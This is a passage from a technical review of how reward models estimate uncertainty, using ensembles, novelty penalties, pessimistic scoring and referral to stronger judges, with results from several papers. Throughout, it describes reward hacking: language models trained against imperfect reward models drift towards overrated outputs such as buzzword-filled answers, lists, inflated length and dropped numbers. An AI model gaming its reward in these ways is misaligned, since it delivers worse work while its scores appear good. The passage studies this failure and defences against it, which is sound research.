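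The Bayesian head has this weakness too. With only the merged feature, its uncertainty about the rigged town is 0.10 after 100 comparisons and 0.001 after a million, the same as for any good town. More data of the same kind would make the model more certain about a town that nobody has judged.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observed both effects in image classifiers. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Given a random dog picture and a random picture of a familiar class, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the dog as more novel with a probability of only 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. In another test, they put a Bayesian last layer on fixed features.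 As the training set grew, this layer became worse at detecting new kinds of objects, and its performance approached that of an ordinary last layer with no uncertainty estimate.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a linear classifier on features of both familiar and novel pictures. A real detector never has the novel examples in advance, but even with them the classifier could not cleanly separate the difficult novel pictures from the familiar ones. Larger networks did better, but the largest, which had been pretrained on pictures from across the internet, still had an error of more than 5 percent. Language models also learn broad features in pretraining, which is how Zhang and colleagues justify using them. This pretraining should make collapse less common, but it doesn't guarantee that the features separate the cases that matter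 for a value judgment.

One remedy is to keep more information about the input in the network's features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proposes SNGP, which constrains the network's layers so that the features still reflect how far apart inputs are. Its output layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary network did. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) later used SNGP in a reward model trained on 6,766 comparisons.

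But not all the extra information is useful. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) finds that constraints on distance reduce collapse, while training a network to reconstruct its input does not reliably prevent it. In the same study, forcing a network trained on plain handwritten digits to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. Irrelevant features also make distances less informative. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of novel pictures, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions worked badly for other sets. A developer can't tell which features to keep without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

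A more accurate model of the familiar data does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and novel ones from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar values is the same at −2 and 2, and using it to rank values places a random novel value as more unusual than a random familiar one 86 percent of the time. Treating larger values as more novel raises this to 92 percent, but requires knowing on which side the novel values lie. The failure can be worse with real networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that some density models assign higher likelihoods to abnormal inputs than to normal ones.

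### Prediction error as a novelty score

Another approach trains a small network on a task it can do well only for familiar options, and treats its mistakes as a sign of novelty. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where programs exploring an environment receive a bonus for reaching states that such a network predicts badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turned the bonus into a penalty.

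Their small network, the predictor, reads a prompt and a response and tries to reproduce the features $T(x,y)$ that a fixed reward model computes in its tenth layer. It trains on typical responses, with no human labels. If $P(x,y)$ is the prediction, the novelty score is the squared error, and the penalised score is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a distance, this score need not be the same for two options with the same features, because the predictor reads the text itself and may still reproduce the features badly for an unusual text.

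For the experiment, the researchers used best-of-n with up to 512 answers to each question from a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems in arithmetic. The tests used new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The percentages of correct answers were:

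| Selection by | GSM8K, best $n$ | GSM8K, $n=512$ | MATH-500, best $n$ | MATH-500, $n=512$ | BigBench-Hard, best $n$ | BigBench-Hard, $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Novelty score alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the accuracy of the reward model's choices fell as the pool grew, from 79.3 percent at the best size to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. The penalty prevented most of this decline and left accuracy at 81.1 percent. On the other two sets, the novelty score did better without the reward model than with it.

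The BigBench-Hard result mostly reflects how bad the reward model was there. Accuracy fell to 1.7 percent as the number of candidates grew, so the candidates it scored highest were wrong far more often than the others. If its score had been unrelated to correctness, choosing by it would have amounted to choosing at random, and accuracy would have stayed about the same. Combining the novelty score with the reward model's score halved accuracy, from 22.1 to 11.0 percent.

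The novelty score added some information of its own. With a single candidate, all three methods must give the same answer, which is the same as choosing at random. The reward model never exceeded 17.3 percent at any $n$, including 1, so random choice scored at most 17.3 percent. Choosing the most familiar-looking of 512 candidates beat random choice by several points, which is surprising at first because the predictor had seen only arithmetic problems.

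Yu and colleagues' published examples suggest that some of the improvement may come from better compliance with the required format, not from better reasoning. The prompt told the language model to put its final number after four hash marks. One long answer to a problem about laundry did not do this and reached the wrong result. It ranked first of 1,000 candidates by reward and 996th after the penalty. A short, correct answer to another problem, in the required format, rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues also note, when discussing the novelty score on its own, that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that the score filters out those that don't.

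In this experiment, "familiar" means similar to the language model's typical outputs. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on those outputs as a convenient substitute for the reward model's own training data. A response can be typical of the language model and still be unlike anything people compared to train the reward model, in which case a low novelty score is no reason to trust the reward.

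### The choice of what to predict

The original exploration method had its predictor imitate a network with random weights. Yu and colleagues also tried this, with worse results. In this comparison, the reward model alone reached 71.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates. At equal penalty strength, the version based on reward-model features reached 81.0 percent and the version based on a random network reached 74.9 percent. The random version's best accuracy did not exceed the best accuracy of the reward model alone at any penalty strength.

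Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a reward model's features represent patterns that matter for its task, so a large error suggests that the response is unusual in some relevant respect. A random network's features aren't organised around the task, so an unfamiliar name could affect them as much as a missing answer, which would make the useful signal hard to detect. However, using the reward model's features makes the score depend on the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to reveal.

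Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simplified ones, but lower final accuracy (78.4 to 80.2 percent, against 81.3 to 82.2 percent). Yu and colleagues conclude that the stronger predictors had also learned to reproduce unfamiliar features. Salehi and colleagues describe the same problem with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Using reconstruction error to detect abnormal inputs assumes that the network will reconstruct them poorly, which isn't always true.

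### Novelty and error

Yu and colleagues proved that their penalty improves best-of-n selection in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that the reward model errs only along unfamiliar directions and that the true reward doesn't depend on those directions. Under these assumptions, a novelty score is a nearly perfect guide to error. When they don't hold, the model can be wrong about a familiar option or right about an unfamiliar one.

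A good town built on floating platforms might be unlike every town in the data, yet a value model that has learned to base its scores on honest surveys and good lives would score it correctly. Penalising the town for being unfamiliar would discard a sound judgment and possibly an excellent option. Li and colleagues make a similar point about images. They argue that a network should usually handle a noisy picture, or one from a new hospital's scanner, correctly instead of just flagging it. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10 percent.

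Familiar-looking options can also get the wrong score. An arithmetic answer may follow the expected format, use ordinary phrases and contain one wrong multiplication. The town with rigged surveys looks familiar to a network that has merged its two features. Even an option from the middle of the training data can be badly overrated if the people who judged similar options made the same mistake, and no measure of distance from that data would reveal the error.

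Researchers could tell these cases apart on the three test sets because every question had a right answer. A mixture of reward and novelty worked best on GSM8K, and the reward model made results worse on BigBench-Hard. Yu and colleagues recommend a stronger penalty where the reward model is less reliable, but measuring its reliability requires correct answers or trusted judgments. They expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but did not test it on them.

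Typical answers may be a poor guide to value questions, many of which have no answer key. If a language model solves most school problems, its typical answers are usually correct, so choosing the most familiar one is a reasonable strategy. There is no similar reason to think that the most typical proposal for running a town is the best one. If it isn't, using the novelty score to choose would still select it, and without an answer key nobody could measure the error.

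## What should be done with an option once it is flagged?

A high standard deviation or novelty score shows that an option's score is doubtful, but the system still has to choose something. It can use the ensemble's mean anyway, take the lowest score that any member gives, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. It can also discard the option, or refer it to a person or to a stronger and more expensive judge. For the three options scored earlier, the first three rules give these values:

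| Rule | F (familiar) | A (members disagree) | C (members agree, true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest member | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | 0.81 | 3.99 |

C ranks first under every rule. Filtering at the earlier threshold, a standard deviation of 0.5, removes A but not C. With referral at the same threshold, someone examines A, and C still ranks first unless that person values A above 4. The choice of rule matters only if C is absent. A then ranks first by the mean, and F ranks first under the two cautious rules.

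### One formula for three rules

The lowest-member and variance rules began as separate heuristics. In 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived both of them, and the mean, from a single formula. Their derivation imagines an adversary who makes an option look bad by giving more weight to the members with low scores, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. If the weights $q_1, \dots, q_K$ add up to 1, the penalised score is

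$$\tilde r = \min_{q}\Big\{\sum_k q_k r_k + \beta \sum_k q_k \log (K q_k)\Big\}$$

The first sum is the reweighted average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights, which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become more concentrated. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one member to another can't lower the total, so $r_k + \beta\log(Kq_k)$ must have the same value $c$ for every member. The weights add up to 1, so $c$ is also the value of the whole expression, and therefore the penalised score. Solving for the weights gives $Kq_k = e^{(c-r_k)/\beta}$. The average of $Kq_k$ over the members is 1, and it follows that

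$$\tilde r = c = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big)$$

For A at $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 60 percent of the weight on the member that scored it 0.5, 36 percent on the member that scored it 1.0, and 4 percent on the other three. This lowers the weighted average to 0.82 and adds a penalty of 0.78, so the penalised score is 1.60.

If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them fixed, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. For values in between, expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, plus further terms that vanish if the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The variance rule therefore approximates the formula, with a multiplier of $1/(2\beta)$.

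The variance rule is too harsh on A, giving it 0.81 when the exact formula gives 1.60. Part of the gap arises because the sample variance divides by 4. Dividing by 5 would give 1.25. The rest comes from the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian with A's mean and standard deviation puts about 12 percent of its probability below 0.5, where no member's score lies. The gap widens at $\beta = 0.25$, where the variance rule gives A −5.75 and the exact formula gives 0.87. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores can justify a value below the lowest score.

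They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. At small $\beta$, the exact formula depends heavily on one or two low scores, and with few models it tends to penalise too little, since a sixth model might have scored A even lower. They also suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the coefficient that limits how far reinforcement learning can move a language model from its starting point. This removes a free parameter, though they acknowledge that the two values serve different purposes and need not match.

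Reversing both signs in the formula produces an optimistic score, which rises with disagreement. At $\beta = 1$, A scores 4.09 and C scores 4.01, so A ranks first. Using this score makes sense for choosing which option people should judge next, but it is risky for choosing which option to act on.

For any $\beta$, the cautious formula returns a value between an option's lowest score and its mean score. C's value therefore never falls below 3.8, so we would not reject C, however cautiously we treated these five scores.

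### Discounting uncertain scores during training

An overrated response does more damage in training than in a single selection, because it teaches the language model to write more responses like it. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a good short answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The group's average is 9, so training mildly discourages the good answer (−0.15 standard deviations) and strongly encourages the long one (+1.66).

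One reward model predicts an interval of plausible ratings as well as a middle value, and the language model's training gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. The intervals are adjusted on held-out data so that a chosen share of them contain the actual rating. That share is guaranteed only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which becomes less true as training changes what the language model writes. The same network produces the score and the interval's width, so for an unfamiliar response the width is also an extrapolation.

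Banerjee and colleagues limit how far training may shift a language model's behaviour, and shifts towards responses with uncertain scores count more towards the limit. They simulated a choice among three options where the worst one had the most uncertain score. Ordinary optimisation had a 39 percent chance of ending up worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15 percent for the variance-aware version. The simulated errors were independent, averaged zero and had known variances, so the variance was an ideal guide to where large errors might occur, and errors like C's could not arise. Banerjee and colleagues note that even in this setting, the ordinary method may do better when the estimated scores are close to the true ones.

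Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the mean instead of subtracting from it. The divisor is 1 plus a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across an ensemble and one across annotators. If the ensemble's standard deviation has a weight of 1 and the annotators agree, F gets 1.73, A gets 0.97 and C gets 3.45. Division keeps positive values positive, but the ranking then depends on where zero lies, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. If every score is 5 points lower, the discounted values become −2.59 for F, −0.65 for A and −0.86 for C, so A, the option with the most disagreement, now ranks first. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score requires a positive mean.

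Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three trap cells that give points without serving the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent made about 4,290 visits to the traps and the discounting agent made 274, or 93.6 percent fewer. Average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Singha treats this drop as intended because the traps' rewards are undeserved. But an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal either, unless the grid deducts many points for each step. The method also assumes that the expected error is bounded by a quantity that grows with the two uncertainties, and C shows how that assumption can fail.

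### Inverse reward design

A similar problem arises when a person writes a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those terrains and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. A new map contains lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

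A more careful robot asks which intentions could have led Alice to write this reward. Let $w$ be the weights she really places on each feature of a route, such as the number of steps on grass, and let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features that result from following $\tilde w$ on the training maps, the model supposes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

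So Alice is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would rate highly on the maps she had in mind. $\beta$ now measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a posterior, a probability distribution over what she might have intended. None of the training maps contains lava, so every possible weight on lava explains her choice equally well, and the posterior for that weight stays as wide as it was before she wrote anything.

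The robot then samples sets of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case reward. Some samples give lava a very low reward, so the robot drives around it. Maximising the average reward over the samples would not produce this caution, because the robot would act exactly as if the average weights were the true ones. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the goal as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

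Worst-case planning needs a reference point for much the same reason that an ensemble's raw scores need centring. If a route has zero for every feature, its reward is zero under all weights, so the planner will choose it unless another route has a positive reward in every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Comparing routes with the starting position makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Comparing routes with the average behaviour on the training maps worked best in their tests.

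One version of the task closely resembles the town with rigged surveys. The robot has two sensors, and both identify every terrain correctly on the training maps. On the new map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The written reward relies on one sensor, but a reward relying on the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot therefore goes to a target that both sensors identify as one, just as a cautious planner would prefer a town with both good features.

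The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in these simulations. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava as the target before the robot planned its route. The method also needs a candidate reward that closely approximates the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, and they note that if the features were red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum would express what Alice wants.

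### How selection weakens a flag

Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates and badly overrates 100 of them. A detector that catches 99 percent of those will miss about one. If that one scores higher than the sound candidates, best-of-n will choose it.

If a detector catches 99 percent of overrated candidates and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. Removing 99 percent of the overrated candidates therefore only reduces the chance of a bad choice from near certainty to about two in three. Reducing it to 1 percent would require a detector that misses one overrated candidate in 10,000. With a million candidates and the same proportion of overrated ones, the original detector would let about 100 through. The odds are better if all the overrated candidates share one flaw, because the detector might then catch all of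 them or none.

Generating fewer candidates also helps. A pool of 100 contains one overrated candidate on average, and the detector misses it about 1 percent of the time. But a smaller pool also contains fewer excellent options. If true quality follows a Gaussian distribution and the model scores sound options accurately, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score inevitably lowers true quality, and proposes a procedure for finding the right amount of selection. Finding that amount requires some measure of true quality, which is not available for options unlike any that have been judged.

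### The cost of caution

Penalties and filters also reject good new options, like the town on floating platforms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason it avoids lava. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the distribution of selected responses close to the usual one, because these penalise every unusual response equally, including slightly unusual ones that really are better.

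Comparing A and F shows how much value a cautious rule can lose. Suppose each of A's five scores is equally likely to be its true value, and F is worth 2. A is then worth 3 on average, so a cautious rule that picks F loses an average of one point per decision. Over many small decisions, choosing the option with the highest mean is the better rule. Caution is easier to defend when one bad outcome would be irreversible, because later successes can't make up for it. The choice of rule also depends on whether five scores from similar models can be treated as a probability distribution.

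Penalising each option separately can be more cautious than necessary, because it assumes the worst about all of them at once, even when the worst cases contradict each other. For example, a plan might build two new towns, one where people report satisfaction but live badly and one where they live well but report dissatisfaction. The first is worth $u$ and the second $v$, and the existing judgments imply that $u + v = 2$. If $u$ could be anything from 0 to 2, either town might be worth nothing, so adding their separate worst cases gives the plan a value of 0, even though it is worth exactly 2 whatever $u$ is.

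Zhang and colleagues look for a single worst-case reward function that covers everything the language model writes, and they proved that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. When GPT-4 and people compared summaries, this method beat separate penalties 67 percent of the time and lost 30 percent. However, it also measured responses against good reference answers, and it beat a version without them by 74 percent to 17. The references may explain more of the improvement than the single worst-case function does.

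Taking a separate worst case at each step can still be worthwhile if the uncertainty estimate is crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that using the worst sampled weights at each step was much more robust than using one worst set for the whole route. They suggest this is because a single sample then only has to capture the danger of one type of terrain, not all types at once.

### Referral and abstention

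A system that abstains ignores the doubtful score and falls back on a default, such as choosing the best unflagged option or leaving things as they are. A system that refers the option tries to replace the doubtful score with a better judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to correcting bad rewards, because the designer's answers can distinguish gold from lava, which a penalty can't do.

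*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* measured the benefit of referring a reward model's most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The reward model compares two responses directly. A control referred the same number of comparisons, chosen at random. RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard tests for reward models, and RM-Bench is designed so that attractive style misleads them.

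| Test | Share referred | Accuracy, most uncertain referred | Accuracy, random referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

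On RewardBench, referring 9 percent of the comparisons to the judge gave 38 percent of the improvement that referring all of them would have given. On RM-Bench, referring 11 percent gave only 18 percent. The uncertain comparisons also took the judge longer than random ones. The researchers referred comparisons by epistemic uncertainty alone because they expected a better judge to be of little help where people really disagree.

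The judge's reliability limits what referral can achieve. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.9 percent for the reward model, but it was still wrong in about one case in five. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for an AI judge's uncertainty to be well calibrated against "the most reliable oversight signal available". If that signal is wrong about some kind of option, a judge calibrated to it may be confidently wrong as well.

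In the choice between A and F, a person's verdict on A has to be right more than 75 percent of the time before following it beats ignoring the flag. If the person can always tell whether A belongs with its three high scores or its two low ones, the system takes A in the first case and F in the second, and averages 3.5 points. Ignoring the flag and following the mean averages 3.0, and always choosing F averages 2.0. If the person guesses at random, following the verdict averages 2.5.

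A wrong verdict can also do lasting harm if it becomes training data. Suppose the ensemble flags the town with rigged surveys, and a person reads a description that mentions the high satisfaction but not the rigging. The person then rates the town as highly as a good one. Retraining on enough verdicts like this pushes every member towards $u = 2$ and $v = 0$. The members then agree, so the ensemble no longer flags the town, and an option like A has become an option like C.

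When the person can't judge an option either, asking more people with the same information doesn't help. The flag is still useful if it prompts someone to collect different evidence, for example by auditing the surveys or visiting the town. Until that evidence arrives, the system has to either abstain or act despite the uncertainty.

Reviewing every flagged option can take a lot of time. If the detector in the 10,000-candidate example also flags 5 percent of the sound options, people have to read 594 candidates, of which 495 are fine. It would be faster to check only the winner, whether or not it is flagged, and move to the runner-up if it fails. This would also catch C, provided the reviewer can recognise what all five models missed.

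## What happened when reward-model ensembles were tested?

An ensemble can help in two ways. Averaging the scores cancels some of the members' individual errors, so choosing outputs by their mean score can give better results even if disagreement is ignored. If five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Disagreement can also flag unreliable scores, but only if it tends to be larger where the mean is more wrong. Most experiments have measured output quality, and only a few have compared disagreement with error directly.

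Much of the direct evidence still comes from tests done between 2022 and 2024, and none of the ensembles in those tests contained a model with more than 3 billion weights.

### Disagreement and error in 2022

Gleave and Irving hoped to use ensemble disagreement to reduce the labelling needed to train reward models. Their models learned from human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. At each step, a selection rule picked the comparison rated most informative from 16 random ones, and its human label was added to the training data, until there were 4,096 labels. If disagreement shows where the models lack knowledge, they should learn faster this way than from comparisons chosen at random. Gleave and Irving tried three selection rules, two of which used the ensemble, and none did significantly better than random choice.

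This was a surprise, because in a 2017 experiment, choosing comparisons by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks. The uncertainty estimates might have been poor, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from this "oracle", so they could calculate how wrong an ensemble was about each comparison.

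The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the best result reported. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 percent of the variance. Under a Gaussian approximation, the comparison with more disagreement in a randomly chosen pair would also have the larger error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because a model with a wide margin of error is sometimes right by luck. If each error were a Gaussian draw with an exactly known standard deviation, and these standard deviations typically differed from their median by a factor of 1.6, the rank correlation would still be below 0.5. So the figure may be low partly because the comparisons were all about equally uncertain.

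Gleave and Irving blamed the ensemble's weakness mainly on the pretrained network that all its members shared. Extrapolating from the trend between 3 and 42 members, they also speculated that thousands might be enough. That seems optimistic, because with 42 members the relative error of the estimated variance is already down to about 22 percent, so imprecision in that estimate can't account for most of the weakness.

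### A large model in place of people

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got a much more favourable result. They tested what happens when a system selects very strongly for a high learned score, which requires judging thousands of answers to every prompt. People can't judge that many, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights instead, following a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced.

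A language model with 1.4 billion weights generated pairs of answers to the training prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25 percent of these labels, since human annotators disagree at least that often. They trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, all starting from the same pretrained network and differing only in the initial weights of their last layer and the order of the data. They then used the small models to select answers or train a language model, and checked the results with the gold model.

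The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. Without label noise, scoring candidates by the ensemble's mean, by its lowest member or with a variance penalty all improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. With noise, the improvement reached about 75 percent. As the number of candidates grew, the gold score did not decline with the lowest-member or variance-penalty rules, but it eventually declined with the mean when labels were noisy.

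A percentage change in a reward score depends on where zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. This table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer beat a single reward model's answer, according to the gold model, with 25 percent label noise:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
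|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million weights | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging the ensemble's scores accounts for most of the benefit, and penalizing disagreement by subtracting it from the mean adds only 1.5 to 3.6 points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points. These figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model serves as the comparison, but they are some of the better evidence that disagreement contains useful information about errors, since the penalty should not have helped otherwise.

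The variance among the reward models' scores also rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean of noisy reward models, but only about 20 percent with the penalty. Training on the mean therefore led the language model towards responses on which the reward models disagreed.

The cautious rules alone reduced the decline during reinforcement learning but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model stopped it without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop the decline, and performance suffered.

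One of the published examples suggests that the gold model is an imperfect judge. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained with the variance penalty named the right airport but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The version trained on a single reward model gave a long and very repetitive answer, but its distance of 10 miles from the centre was much more accurate.

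In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues used a similar set-up to test an ensemble that needs less compute. They trained three linear heads together with one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. When a gold model scored the outputs, this worked about as well as three separate reward models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ensembles need a lot of variety, unless much of the benefit in these set-ups comes from something else, such as averaging or general caution. Ahmed and colleagues measured whether the outputs improved, but not whether the heads disagreed more where they were wrong.

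### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments and their more varied set of reward models. The set had 25 models for each task and model size, five from each of five pretraining runs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

These models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons but often chose different responses. At the largest size, 3 billion weights, two models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 new Reddit summaries only 40 percent of the time, while two from the same run agreed 57 percent of the time. With 64 summaries to choose from, agreement fell to 26 percent for different runs and 43 percent for the same run.

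Two reward models can choose different summaries without either being wrong, because a pool of 64 may contain several equally good ones. Scoring the chosen summary with other reward models is a more telling test. At the largest size, a model scored its own best-of-64 choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above average, and models from other runs 1.68. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. Larger models did not fix the problem, since the loss was 20 percent at the smallest size and 26 percent at the middle one.

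Ensembles of five reward models recovered some of the performance that single models lost. In the table, a win means that a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, scored the selected response higher than an ordinary response from the language model. The ensembles selected the response with the highest mean score from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
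|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The order is the same in every row. For the largest models, the pretraining ensemble cut the share of summaries that failed to win by about a third, from 14.7 to 10 percent. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million weights each did about as well on summaries as a single model with 3 billion.

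None of this improvement came from flagging, because the mean ignores disagreement. When Eisenstein and colleagues used disagreement, it made little difference. With the largest pretraining ensemble on summaries, subtracting the standard deviation gave a win rate of 89.5 percent and taking the lowest score gave 88.3 percent, both slightly worse than the mean. But at the smallest size, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 percent.

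The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning, which can move a language model further from its usual outputs. In a dialogue experiment using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty for drifting from those outputs to a quarter of its earlier strength. The larger reward model's average score for the responses fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

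The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to evaluate the largest models' results. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' outputs above those of single models. But in reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more cases where quality fell with further training, which suggests that the larger reward model had scored outputs too high.

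### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, and found five that even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of answers in a list format rose to about 50 percent. In the human comparisons it was about 8 percent, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like that long.
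- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled. People had shown only a slight preference for copying.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes few specific claims has few chances to be wrong.

A list can be a good answer, and the researchers did not ask people whether these lists were worse. But lists were equally common among the answers that people preferred and the ones they rejected, so frequency alone would not have taught the reward models to favour them. The models must have learned the preference indirectly, and they applied it to the answers of a language model that wrote lists six times as often as they appeared in the training data.

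Disagreement between the reward models is of little use here, because a language model trained against the ensemble moved in the same direction as language models trained against its individual members. In the factual task, ensembles of either kind brought only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because every reward model rewarded writing less.

### Why the two papers disagree

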